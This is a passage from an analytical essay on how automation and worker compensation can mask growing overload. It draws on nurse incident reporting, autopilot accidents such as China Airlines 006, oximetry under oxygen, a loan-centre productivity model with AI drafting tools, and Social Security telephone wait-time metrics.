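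However, on wards that already reported at the moderate rate, each registered nurse above the required number on an early or late shift was associated with 9% fewer reports. Cook and colleagues interpret this as a real gain in safety. On their reading, extra nurses can raise the number of reports by giving staff time to write them, and lower it by preventing incidents. Some of the pattern may also arise because the researchers counted reports per nurse on duty, a figure that falls when a ward adds nurses, even if the number of incidents stays the same.

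Pedroja (2008), in *The tipping point*, found the opposite relationship. Over 515 days, incident reports weighted by the harm to patients rose as a hospital became busier. Comparisons between whole hospitals show no clear relationship. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.9 million English reports and found that hospitals' reporting rates in a single year had no significant association with nurses per bed or mortality. They concluded that reporting rates should not be used to measure hospital safety, although England's regulator was using them that way. A hospital's yearly average would also hide overload on particular wards or nights.

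Much of this disagreement makes sense if strain affects reports of harmless incidents more than reports of harm. Halbesleben, Wakefield and colleagues (2008), in *Nurse Burnout and Patient Safety Outcomes*, found that burnout among nurses at an American veterans' hospital had no association with event reporting in general, but nurses with more burnout were less likely to report mistakes that had caused no harm. In the English data that Howell and colleagues studied, 70% of reports concerned incidents without harm, so the total would fall if busy staff stopped reporting those. Reports of harm may be steadier, but they are far from complete. Levinson (2012), in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that American hospital staff had not reported any of the "never events" (mistakes so serious that they should never happen) that inspectors had identified.

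The content of staff reports can be more useful than their number. Of the first 3,600 reports to an Australian intensive-care scheme, 89 described a shortage of nurses and 373 involved a shortage as a contributing factor, according to *Problems Associated with Nursing Staff Shortage*. A manager can learn from such a report that a unit was short of nurses, even if many other incidents went unrecorded.

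### Workload complaints

The Minnesota Nurses Association's *2017 CFSS Report* (2018) describes a union complaint form on which nurses record short-staffed shifts and the resulting problems in 17 categories, including delayed medicines, unanswered call lights and double shifts. The union's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) presents the form as a supplement to hospitals' incident reports, which record errors and harm.

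The union's *Staffing Report 2016* (2017) lists 2,062 forms filed by nurses in 2014, 2,741 in 2015 and 3,000 in 2016. Nurses filed 3,054 in 2017. The union stressed that the count rose in 2016 even though more than 22% of the members entitled to file forms were on strike for seven weeks. But a strike of that size removes only about 3% of a year's nursing time. Correcting for it would raise the 2016 count to roughly 3,090 and turn the small increase in 2017 into a small decrease.

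The clearer pattern is a jump of a third in 2015, followed by slower growth. Staffing may have worsened quickly and then more slowly, or the union may have promoted its form until most of the nurses willing to use it were doing so. The counts alone don't show which explanation is right. A union also has an interest in a high count, which gives managers an excuse to discount it.

England has official channels with a similar purpose. Ward staff can report the red-flag events on NICE's list, and doctors in training can file an exception report when their working hours differ from their agreed schedule. A report about hours should identify a doctor who stays late to finish checking patients, but it would probably miss one who checks them too quickly and leaves on time, even though that doctor's patients may be in more danger.

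Complaints can also stop because they achieve nothing. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." Ignoring complaints can therefore reduce their number, just as solving the underlying problem does. Formal reporting may also fall when staff hear nothing back. Only 23% of the nurses in Li and colleagues' survey agreed that they received feedback after reporting a near miss. Those who perceived more feedback were more likely to have reported something, but this may be partly because replies go to people who file reports. In England, Howell and colleagues found higher reporting rates at hospitals where more staff said they heard about changes made after incidents, though the correlation was weak (0.20).

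### Problems that nurses fix themselves

People can mask problems even without automation. The nurses whom Tucker and Edmondson observed usually removed the immediate obstacle, returned to the patient and told nobody about the problem. The researchers call this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving, which also deals with the cause, was rare, even though they counted any attempt to draw attention to the problem as second-order.

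One night nurse, for example, ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the people who supplied the linen did not find out that they had sent too little. The other unit now had less, so its nurses might run out next. The nurse also took extra sets for her colleagues, which was considerate but made them less likely to notice the shortage.

Tucker and Edmondson attribute this behaviour to qualities that hospitals usually value. Nurses take personal responsibility for their patients, units run with no spare time, and managers leave capable staff to work independently. Seven of the nine nurses asked about it also said they found solving a problem alone satisfying. Solving problems this way took nurses an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift, which they could otherwise have spent watching their patients.

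Tucker and Edmondson call the result an illusory equilibrium. Each quick fix removes an obstacle, so the ward seems to be coping, but it also uses up time and energy that nurses would need to get the causes removed, and the same problems return. Eventually nurses become exhausted and some resign, and those who remain have even less energy for lasting repairs. Tucker and Edmondson based this account on observation and interviews, and did not measure the cycle over time. Part of it is supported by a 2015 study by Hewitt and Chreim, cited in ECRI's *Reporting and Second-Order Problem Solving*, in which doctors, pharmacists and nurses mostly chose to fix a problem and forget it, even when it kept recurring and threatened safety.

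Most of the problems in the original study were failures of supply or communication, but some were competing demands on nurses' time. Nurses absorbed these by shortening their lunches, postponing breaks and staying late. *Safety implications of different forms of understaffing among nurses*, a study from the Covid-19 pandemic, shows the connection with overload more directly. It reports that nurses on short-staffed units used more safety workarounds, but these led to near misses only when nurses were also having many mental lapses. A ward could therefore rely on workarounds for some time with few near misses to report.

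But people who compensate for a shortage eventually tire, and a rise in sick leave or resignations may alert a manager who has seen no reports. Managers can also hear about problems sooner by being on the unit, and Tucker and Edmondson observed that they were more likely to learn of problems when they were there.

### Would it matter if these signals disappeared?

Staff leave most problems unreported, and the reports they do make depend heavily on who their manager is. Someone could therefore argue that an institution loses little if automation suppresses such poor signals.

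This argument does not distinguish between a signal that gives the wrong level and one that has stopped responding. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low can still show a gain in weight, unlike one stuck at 70 kilos. If nurses always report a tenth of the care they miss, their reports will understate the problem but will still double when missed care doubles, so a manager can detect the increase without knowing the true level.

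Staff reports can reveal overload only if they capture a roughly constant share of problems as the workload changes. Missed-care surveys probably come closest to meeting this condition, since their results follow staffing levels in many countries. Total counts of near-miss reports do not meet it, because the share that staff report may shrink just when near misses become more common. A hospital that lost its near-miss reports would therefore lose little warning of overload, but it would lose descriptions of particular hazards.

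A count that moves in the wrong direction can still be useful when compared with another. In London, reports of harmless incidents fell while reports of harm held steady. Among the mental health wards, the locations most willing to report tended to have the largest share of harmless incidents. If reports of harmless incidents fall but reports of harm do not, a manager has reason to ask whether staff have stopped reporting.

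Agreement between missed care, complaints and reports of harm is also useful, because they fail as signals for partly different reasons. But automating the most tiresome work might reduce missed tasks and complaints together, and a manager could mistake this for independent confirmation that the overload had ended.

Suppose nurses on a ward take 10% of observations late on a normal night and 20% on a short-staffed one. Many of the delays in the 10% may be harmless, but the difference between the nights still reveals the shortage. Once sensors take the readings, none are late on either night, even if nobody has time to act on an abnormal result. A missed-care questionnaire would lose only part of its value, because nurses could still record that they had no time to talk to patients or watch them closely. But the total score would fall as software took over tasks on the list, so the manager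 would need to look separately at the tasks nurses still do.

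## How automatic compensation conceals a growing fault

Aviation has good evidence on how automation can conceal a growing problem, because flight recorders store both an aircraft's movements and its autopilot's corrections. An autopilot is a controller, a device that compares what a system is doing with what it should be doing and corrects the difference. The better it works, the less a pilot sees of whatever is pushing the aircraft off course.

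### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident that followed in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

In light turbulence, the automatic throttle reduced power on all four engines and then increased it again. Three engines responded, but the outermost engine on the right wing did not, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing thrust. With more thrust on the left than on the right, a 747 swings to the right and its right wing drops. A pilot flying by hand would correct this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left, which raises the right wing by moving panels on both wings.

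| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Between 10:12:30 and 10:13:43, the control wheel's deflection more than tripled, while the bank changed by about one degree. The aircraft's heading drifted by only about four degrees in almost three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, the wheel was the only thing in the cockpit that showed the situation getting worse. Pilots do not normally include it in their instrument scan, and the captain did not have his hands on it.

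After reaching its limit, the autopilot stayed connected and held the wheel over while the aircraft rolled slowly to the right. The captain was concentrating on the airspeed. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster, and within four seconds the wheel had returned to the centre. The aircraft was already banked at 64 degrees, and it had now lost the correction that had been slowing its roll. The 747 rolled over and fell almost 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The captain, disoriented in cloud, regained control only when he could see the horizon again. The forces tore away parts of the tail. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

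The crew knew throughout that they had an engine problem, but not how much correction the autopilot was applying. The failure itself was manageable, since the same engine had lost power on two other flights that week without further trouble. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. It also concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

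The autopilot hid an early warning from the captain, but that explains only part of the delay. He also missed a later warning on the instrument beside his airspeed indicator, which showed the aircraft banking further and further to the right for about 50 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot.

### The arithmetic of compensation

A simple model shows why the early warning disappears. Let *d* be the disturbance, *u* the controller's correction and *e* the error that an operator can see:

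e = d − u

As long as the disturbance, *d*, is no greater than the controller's maximum correction, *U*, the correction equals *d* and the visible error is zero. Once *d* exceeds *U*, the correction stays at *U* and the visible error is *d* − *U*.

Suppose the disturbance grows by one unit a minute and the maximum correction is 20 units.

| Minute | Disturbance | Correction | Visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
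| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 5 |

The display looks normal for 20 minutes. If the controller disconnects at that point, the operator suddenly faces all 20 units.

The controller also uses up the time in which the operator could have acted. Suppose an operator notices any error of two units and can correct up to ten by hand. Without the controller, the operator would notice the problem after two minutes and have another eight before it became unmanageable. With the controller, the operator notices after 22 minutes, when the disturbance is already more than twice what they can correct.

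During those 20 minutes, the controller's correction equals the disturbance, so the fault shows up in the correction instead of the output. An observer who knew the controller's limit and the disturbance's growth rate could check the correction after 12 minutes and calculate that eight minutes remained before the controller reached its limit. At the limit, the correction stops changing and the error in the output begins to grow. An observer therefore has to watch both the correction and the output to track the disturbance throughout.

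Many real controllers leave a small error uncorrected. In the simplest type, the correction *u* is proportional to the error *e*, so *u* = *k* × *e*, and a disturbance *d* leaves a visible error of *d* ÷ (1 + *k*). If *k* is 19, a disturbance of 20 units leaves an error of one unit. A careful observer might detect that error, but ordinary fluctuations could easily hide it.

The model also treats the disturbance as independent of the correction, but on the 747 the autopilot's correction made the problem worse as well as hiding it. Holding the wings up without the rudder made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it further. As the speed fell, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to get the same effect.

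### A fuel leak and an icing accident

*The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), by Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, describes another crew that caught a similar problem in time. The case came from NASA's collection of voluntary safety reports. An airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when its second officer noticed that the fuel level in the number 3 tank was falling, even though he was feeding all three engines from the number 2 tank. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the two sides were by then about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

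The autopilot had hidden the leak's effect on the aircraft's balance, but it did not affect the fuel gauge. The crew found the fault because they had a signal from outside the control loop and because the second officer mentioned a reading he could not explain.

All three of them could have seen the wheel turning earlier. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the report of the original incident. A single re-enactment is weak evidence, but it suggests an operator can overlook the controller's compensation even when it is in plain view.

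A 1994 plane crash at Roselawn, Indiana, is a weaker example of automation hiding a growing fault than investigators first thought. On 31 October, an ATR-72, a twin-propeller airliner, crashed after circling in freezing drizzle, killing all 68 people on board. A week later, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) warned that the autopilot on this type of aircraft could mask the start of instability. The NTSB believed the autopilot would compensate for changing forces on the ailerons, the hinged panels that make an aircraft roll, until it reached a threshold and disconnected.

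The final report, the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), describes a more sudden event. A ridge of ice formed on the wing behind the de-icing equipment. Small increases in drag suggest that ice was building up as early as 24 minutes before the pilots lost control, but the ridge did not seriously disturb the ailerons until the crew retracted the flaps and the wing met the air at a steeper angle. The airflow over the right aileron then broke away, and the ailerons swung over. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, the autopilot disconnected about half a second after the ailerons first moved.

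The ice had built up gradually, but there is no sign that the autopilot's effort rose with it. The flight recorder did not store the force on the control wheel, so investigators could not rule out a small increase. Roselawn more closely resembles the 747 case in how control passed to the pilots. Holding the wings level would have taken about 60 pounds of force on the wheel, and the pilots had no warning that they would have to supply it. The FAA later prohibited crews of aircraft with similar controls from using the autopilot when they could see signs of severe icing, partly because an autopilot may hide changes that a pilot would feel through the controls. Roselawn also shows that watching the controller's effort may give no useful warning if a fault has little effect until it crosses a threshold.

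### Finding faults while the controller is running

Control engineers have long known that feedback makes a fault harder to detect by weakening its visible effect, as *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes. Detecting faults inside feedback loops has become its own research problem, according to *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (2022). A common solution is to give a detector both the controller's commands and the measured output. The detector uses a mathematical model to predict how a healthy system would respond to those commands, and a gap between prediction and measurement suggests a fault. In the 2013 paper's tests, detectors of this general kind found all three faults that researchers introduced while a controller was running.

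This approach needs an accurate model of the healthy system. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that doesn't. They flew a small four-rotor drone 247 times with undamaged propeller blades or with 10% or 15% damage to the blade tips. At 10% damage, the drone followed almost the same path as an undamaged one, so its flight did not reveal the damage. It occasionally went out of control at 15% in demanding conditions, and did so consistently at around 30%.

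The researchers measured fluctuations in rotor speeds, which show what the controller is doing, much as the wheel did on the 747. A system close to instability usually takes longer to settle after a small disturbance, so each speed measurement resembles the previous one more closely. This resemblance increased with the damage. A resemblance value picked at random from the damaged flights would be higher than one from the undamaged flights 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%, compared with 50% if damage made no difference.

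The experiment therefore supports the idea that a controller's activity can reveal damage that the output hides. But at 10% damage the signal was weak, and a single value would have detected the damage little better than chance. The method also requires a baseline record of the system in good condition, and it cannot identify the fault or show how close the system is to its limit. Van Beers and colleagues point out that a system already near instability at baseline may fail before the indicator changes much. A ward that has been short of nurses since measurements began would have the same problem.

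### Oxygen and the pulse oximeter

A close equivalent in medicine involves the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Nurses often watch it for signs that a patient is breathing too little, for example after a large dose of an opioid painkiller. Extra oxygen through a mask can keep the reading near normal while breathing fails.

A standard equation in physiology shows why. At sea level, the pressure of oxygen in the air sacs of the lungs, in millimetres of mercury, is roughly:

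oxygen pressure = 713 × fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air − carbon dioxide pressure ÷ 0.8

When a patient breathes ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, the normal pressures in the air sacs are about 40 mmHg for carbon dioxide and 100 mmHg for oxygen. If the amount of fresh air reaching the air sacs falls by half, carbon dioxide eventually rises to about 80 mmHg and oxygen drops to about 50 mmHg, so the oximeter shows a reading well below normal. But if the same patient is inhaling 30% oxygen, the oxygen pressure is still about 114 mmHg. In someone with otherwise healthy lungs, the oximeter reading then stays close to normal, although the blood contains twice the usual amount of carbon dioxide, which can make the patient drowsy and harder to rouse.

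The oximeter is working correctly and the oxygen is helping the patient, but the reading is no longer a reliable guide to breathing, because the treatment corrects the oxygen level without restoring the breathing. A nurse has to count breaths or measure carbon dioxide to detect the problem. The National Early Warning Score partly allows for this by adding two points whenever a patient is receiving extra oxygen, so the score reflects the treatment as well as the oxygen level.

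This example is closer than the 747 to what might happen on an automated ward. Sensors that take every reading on time reduce the figure for overdue observations, just as the mask raises the oxygen level. In both cases, the improved figure doesn't show whether the process that used to keep it normal is still working.

### Is automation the problem, or poor feedback?

Norman used the engine failure and the fuel leak to argue that people blame automation itself for problems caused by its design. He accepted that automation had made flying safer. In his view, accidents happen because automatic systems can take over a task but cannot handle every abnormality, and because they do not keep people informed as conditions change. Designers leave out this feedback because the equipment can do its job without it.

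He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the engine lost power or the fuel drained away, the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and the captain would look for the cause. The captain is equally removed from the controls in both situations, but the autopilot does not report its growing corrections.

Norman supported this with an accident in which automation played no part. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, and possibly died, at the controls. The first officer made nearly all the required calls and got no reply, but he was not alarmed because the captain seldom replied and often flew low. The captain was also president of the airline and had recently hired him. In earlier United Airlines simulator tests, captains pretended to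 be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

The Cape Cod crash shows that people can lose track of a situation without automation, but it also weakens the thought experiment, which assumes that the first officer speaks up. Many people who compensate for a problem say nothing about it, as the nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed usually did. Those nurses' managers got little more warning than a silent autopilot would have given them, so replacing people with software removes a warning only if those people would have given one.

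A second difficulty with Norman's argument is that the autopilot did provide feedback in both the engine failure and the fuel leak, because it turned the wheel in front of the pilots. Norman acknowledged this and concluded that information also has to reach people in a form they will notice, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this in general. Alarms that sound whenever a single instrument crosses a threshold were already so numerous and unreliable that they caused problems of their own.

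The NTSB put more weight on the fact that the captain was not flying by hand. It judged that if he had been, he would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance, because he would have been correcting for it himself. This explanation is compatible with Norman's. Flying by hand gives a pilot constant feedback, and the autopilot took over the work without replacing that feedback. The same could happen on a hospital ward if readings were automated, because a nurse who takes them by hand notices when there are too many patients without needing a report.

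If Norman is right, masking is avoidable, because designers could make software report how much it is compensating. But supervisors can also lose the skills they need to take over, which may make monitoring an automated system harder than doing the work, and better feedback would not solve that problem.

### How far a ward resembles an aircraft

Woods and Branlat, who study organisations, describe a similar pattern among people in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*. They call it decompensation, which occurs when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as challenges mount. Their examples include urban fire-fighting and crisis management. A fire commander, for instance, might contain a spreading fire by sending in one reserve crew after another. An observer who watched only the edge of the fire would think the situation stable until no crews were left, but one who also counted the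 reserves would see them running out.

Skill makes this kind of effort harder to see. Woods (2019) argues that people who have adapted well to their work do it with an ease that "hides the difficulty of the demands resolved". He also thinks that systems keep running because some people supply extra capacity that others overlook. The nurses who made up for the shortfall by staying late without pay are a good example.

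The comparison between a ward and an aircraft has limits, however. The 747's autopilot had one main task in this episode, holding the aircraft on course, and investigators could compare its effort with a single angle of bank. A ward has many outputs, including observations, medicines, conversations and discharges, and software may keep some of these on schedule while others get worse. This makes complete masking less likely than the model implies, because some signals, like the fuel gauge, will lie outside the automated task. It also means that no single figure can show a manager that the ward is coping.

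A ward has no known limit either. The 747's autopilot had a fixed maximum correction, so the captain could in principle have compared the wheel's position with that limit. The amount of work nurses can check properly depends on who is on duty, how ill the patients are and how tired everyone has become. Managers can also change the balance between workload and capacity by borrowing staff, closing beds or postponing operations, as the Korean heart surgery unit did. A manager may therefore see that a ward is working harder without being able to calculate how much capacity is left, and monthly or even daily figures are far too sparse for the kind of analysis that worked on the drones.

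The most important difference is what the automation corrects. The autopilot kept the 747 flying level until it reached its limit. It concealed a shrinking safety margin, but the passengers had not yet been harmed. On the hypothetical ward that gained sensors and lost a nurse, the sensors correct the record of observations but not the shortage of attention. Eight patients are at risk from the first night, and there may be no sudden collapse to reveal the danger. Any extra deaths would be scattered over months among patients who were already ill.

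A sudden handover is still possible if the sensors fail. The nurses would then have to take all the readings by hand again. When they last did this, they had one more nurse and still left eight patients' observations overdue.

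## How managers mistake thinner checking for higher productivity

Just as an autopilot's corrections show up in the position of the control wheel, staff who hurry to compensate for a shortage of people spend less time on each case, which many institutions record. Managers tend to welcome shorter handling times because they look like efficiency, but they look the same whether staff have found a better way to work or have stopped checking things they used to check.

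### A bank's lending centre

*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) presents a mathematical model of this mistake, based on a centre that handled consumer loans for a major UK bank. Oliva and Sterman used interviews, observation and the centre's records to estimate how people there responded to pressure. They argue that services are especially prone to losing quality in this way because the work is labour-intensive, staff produce the service as the customer receives it, and its quality is hard to see.

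The model starts with the hours of work the centre needs each day. These depend on how many cases are waiting, how quickly the centre aims to clear them, and the standard time per case, meaning the time that people at the centre regard as right for one case:

required capacity = (backlog ÷ target delay) × standard time per case

R = (B ÷ D) × S

Work pressure is the shortage of hours as a share of the hours available, C:

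work pressure = (required capacity − actual capacity) ÷ actual capacity

w = (R − C) ÷ C

Staff under pressure spend less time on each case. From the centre's data, Oliva and Sterman estimated that:

time per case = standard time per case × exp(−0.64 × work pressure)

T = S × exp(−0.64 × w)

Here exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. Pressure of 10% shortens the time per case by about 6%, and pressure of 50% by about 27%.

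As people come to see the faster pace as normal, the standard shifts, so the change can outlast the busy period. In the model, the standard moves towards the time that staff actually spend, with a time constant of about 19 weeks. If staff kept up the faster pace, the standard would move halfway to it in about 13 weeks. Oliva and Sterman found no recovery in the standard when staff had time to spare.

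The standard falls in busy months and doesn't rise again in quiet ones, so ordinary variation gradually lowers it. In 500 simulations with steady demand, it fell by an average of 3.1% a year. At that rate, a case that took 36 minutes would take about 26 minutes ten years later. Few managers would find a gain of 3% a year in cases per employee alarming, and many would set it as a target.

The simulations show only what follows from the model's rules, which Oliva and Sterman fitted to a single workplace. Time per case is also an imperfect measure of quality, since some of the time staff cut may have been useless. But a manager who sees only that cases take less time can't tell whether staff cut useful work.

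### Ten reviewers and 120 cases

An invented example shows how the shortage disappears from the figures. Ten reviewers each have six hours a day to check loan applications, or 60 hours in total. Each day 100 applications arrive, and the standard is 36 minutes per application, so the reviewers have exactly enough time.

Applications then rise to 120 a day, which would take 72 hours at the standard pace. Work pressure is 20%, and the time per case falls to about 0.53 hours. A few months later, everyone treats 0.53 hours as the standard time. By that standard, the 120 cases require about 63 hours, and the measured shortage is under 6%.

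| Stage | Standard (hours per case) | Hours required | Measured pressure | Time actually spent (hours) | Cases finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases a day | 0.60 | 60 | 0% | 0.60 | 100 |
| Cases rise to 120 | 0.60 | 72 | 20% | 0.53 | 114 |
| Standard falls to 0.53 | 0.53 | 63 | 5.6% | 0.51 | 118 |
| Standard falls to 0.51 | 0.51 | 61 | 1.9% | 0.50 | 119 |

The table leaves out unfinished cases, which would pile up and add to the pressure, and overtime, which would relieve some of it. On these simple assumptions, the standard settles at half an hour and the measured shortage falls to zero. But the team has no more staff and no fewer applications than before, so it is still 12 hours short every day against the original standard of 0.6 hours.

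The manager had a warning at the start, when the shortage measured 20% and six cases a day went unfinished. Both signs faded within months because the reviewers had adjusted to the shortage. This didn't require anyone to hide anything or even notice that the standard had changed.

### False learning

People usually get faster at a task with repetition without doing it worse, so a manager who sees handling times fall can reasonably attribute the drop to learning. In Oliva and Sterman's model, managers mistake the shorter times for learning and conclude that they need fewer staff, which makes a temporary shortage permanent.

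Suppose applications return to 100 a day after the standard has settled at half an hour per application. The work now seems to require only 50 hours a day, and the ten reviewers supply 60. When one of them leaves, the manager sees no reason to hire a replacement, because the remaining nine supply 54 hours and appear to have four to spare. Under the original standard, the same applications would take 60 hours, six more than the nine reviewers supply.

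The next busy period starts from this lower base. If applications rise to 120 again, the measured pressure on nine reviewers is 11%, and the time per case falls to about 0.47 hours. The manager then treats that time as the new standard and uses it to justify another cut. The nurses who solved supply problems without telling anyone kept their managers from learning of a shortage, but these reviewers' shorter times look to their manager like evidence of a surplus.

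The size of the backlog depends on how much reviewers hurry under pressure. If they refused to hurry, they would finish 100 of the 120 cases each day, and after a five-day week the backlog would equal a full day's work, which the manager could hardly miss. If they responded twice as strongly to pressure as the bank's staff did, they could finish all 120 on the first day, and no queue would ever form. A team that insists on full checks therefore produces worse-looking figures than one that hurries.

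The damage lasts because the standard falls in busy periods but does not rise again in quiet ones. If it rose as readily as it fell, most of the damage would repair itself, and steady demand would cause little long-term erosion. The speed of hiring also matters because the standard keeps falling until recruits arrive. If two new reviewers took six months to arrive and staff kept up the faster pace in the meantime, the standard would have moved about three-quarters of the way to that pace before the reviewers started, and the manager might already have cancelled their posts.

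### Adding AI to the team

AI makes the shorter handling time easier to believe, because software that drafts decisions or sorts cases can save time. Suppose a reviewer spends 0.6 hours on each case, 0.2 writing and 0.4 checking. The bank introduces an AI tool that drafts the decision letters, and soon the team is finishing 120 cases a day at 0.5 hours each. The tool may have reduced the writing time, the reviewers may be checking less, or both.

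| | Real gain | Thinner checking |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, including correcting the draft | 0.1 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Checking | 0.4 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Total time per case | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Cases finished per day | 120 | 120 |
| Backlog and overtime | None | None |
| Share of serious errors caught (assumed) | 90% | 75% |
| Serious errors missed per day, if one case in ten has one | 1.2 | 3 |

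In the left-hand column, the tool has halved the writing time and the reviewers check as carefully as before. In the right-hand column, the drafts need so much correction that the tool saves no time, and the reviewers have made up the difference by checking less. The manager's usual figures are the same in both columns. Most real teams would probably save some time but also check somewhat less.

The number of errors reviewers report would not be enough to tell whether checking had become thinner. Reviewers would report about 11 errors a day with full checking and nine with thinner checking, and a manager could easily take the lower number as a sign that the AI was producing cleaner cases. The missed errors would come to light only when borrowers complained or failed to repay, perhaps years later. To detect thinner checking in time, the bank needs a measure of quality that does not depend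 on the hurried reviewers, such as a second, unhurried check of a random sample.

Software that screens cases before they reach a person creates a different problem, because it changes the mix of work. Suppose that 40 of the 120 daily applications are simple and take 0.3 hours each, while the other 80 take 0.75 hours each. Together they need 72 hours, an average of 0.6 hours per application, as before. If an AI system clears the 40 simple cases without making mistakes, the remaining 80 need 60 hours, which is exactly what the ten reviewers can supply, so the overload ends.

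But a manager who multiplies 80 cases by the old standard of 0.6 hours gets 48 hours, and concludes that two of the ten reviewers are no longer needed. The remaining eight then have 48 hours to do 60 hours of work. The true pressure is 25%, worse than before the bank bought the software, while the measured pressure is zero. In this case the software worked perfectly, and the harm came from a staffing decision based on an outdated average. If the eight reviewers then hurry, as the bank's staff did, their faster pace will appear to confirm the decision.

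### Social Security's telephone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to about 75 million people. In 2025 it cut its staff while expanding its automated telephone service, and it has since reported large productivity gains. Romig and O'Connor (2026) report in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* that the agency lost roughly 7,500 employees, or 13%, between January 2025 and January 2026. They write for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group that opposed the cuts.

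According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the agency said productivity rose 10% in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, and another 8% in 2026. Together these make a gain of about 19%. The agency also reported that the average speed of answer on its national telephone line fell from 28 minutes in 2024 to 5.6 minutes in 2026.

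People who receive benefits often call to correct or prevent a mistake, so phone calls help catch errors. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call by John McGing, a former Social Security employee, who wanted to know how to prevent overpayments to his son that the government might later claim back. The automated agent kept giving stock answers to questions he hadn't asked, until it malfunctioned and transferred him to a person.

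Outsiders can judge the agency's telephone figures better than most because the figures have been independently reviewed. Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed them in 2025, and the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, agreed to the review. The results appear in SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). The auditors recalculated the monthly figures for the 2025 fiscal year, found them accurate, and concluded that service had improved. But their explanation of how the agency calculates wait times shows why an accurate figure misled many people.

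### How a two-hour wait becomes zero

When a caller asks for an employee and the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers to call back. If the caller accepts immediately, the wait counts as zero in the average speed of answer, however long the callback takes to arrive. In the 2025 fiscal year, employees handled 23.8 million calls through callbacks and 9.3 million from people who stayed on the line. Callbacks took an average of 109 minutes to arrive.

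By September 2025 the average speed of answer was 7 minutes. People who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes, and people who chose a callback waited 62. If callers split between the two in the same proportions as over the whole year, the average time to reach an employee was about 50 minutes.

A measure built in this way can improve while everyone's wait stays the same or gets longer. If 50 of 100 callers hold for an hour and the other 50 get a callback after an hour, the average speed of answer is 30 minutes, because callbacks count as zero wait. Suppose 80 callers later choose callbacks, which now take 90 minutes, while 20 still hold for an hour. The measure drops to 12 minutes, although the actual average wait has risen from 60 minutes to 84.

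Something like this happened for part of 2025. The table combines figures taken directly from the audit with the June hold time, which comes from the same audit as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

| Month | Employees available for the line | Average speed of answer | Average wait for those who stayed on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
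| October 2024 | 4,672 | 12.7 minutes | 51 minutes |
| January 2025 | 4,518 | 29.7 minutes | 100 minutes |
| June 2025 | 4,052 | 13.3 minutes | 64.5 minutes |
| September 2025 | 4,899 | 7.0 minutes | 19 minutes |

Between October and June, the line lost 13% of its staff. The average speed of answer was almost the same in both months, but people who stayed on hold waited about a quarter longer in June. The average probably hid this because more callers had chosen callbacks, which were counted as zero waits. An official who watched only the published average would have thought the line was serving callers just as quickly with fewer staff.

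Over the longer period from January to September, the published figure correctly showed that waits were getting shorter. It fell by 76%, while time on hold fell by 81% and callback times fell from 152 minutes to 62. But the figure greatly understated how long people still waited.

The average also leaves out callers who never reached an employee. About 25 million calls in the year ended without service because the caller gave up, missed the callback or heard a busy message, or because the agency cancelled callbacks it had not made by the end of the day.

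### Calls that the software handles

The automated agent answers 74 frequently asked questions. An agency spokesperson quoted by Government Executive (2025) said that it simply matches the caller's words to those questions. In the 2025 fiscal year, automation of all kinds handled 35 million of the 94 million calls, slightly more than employees did.

Government Executive (2025) also reported that some officials feared the agency had begun to count the time taken to reach the software as the time taken to get an answer. The audit does not support this. The clock starts only when a caller has asked for an employee, so calls that the software handles entirely do not enter the average, though they do count towards the number of "customers served".

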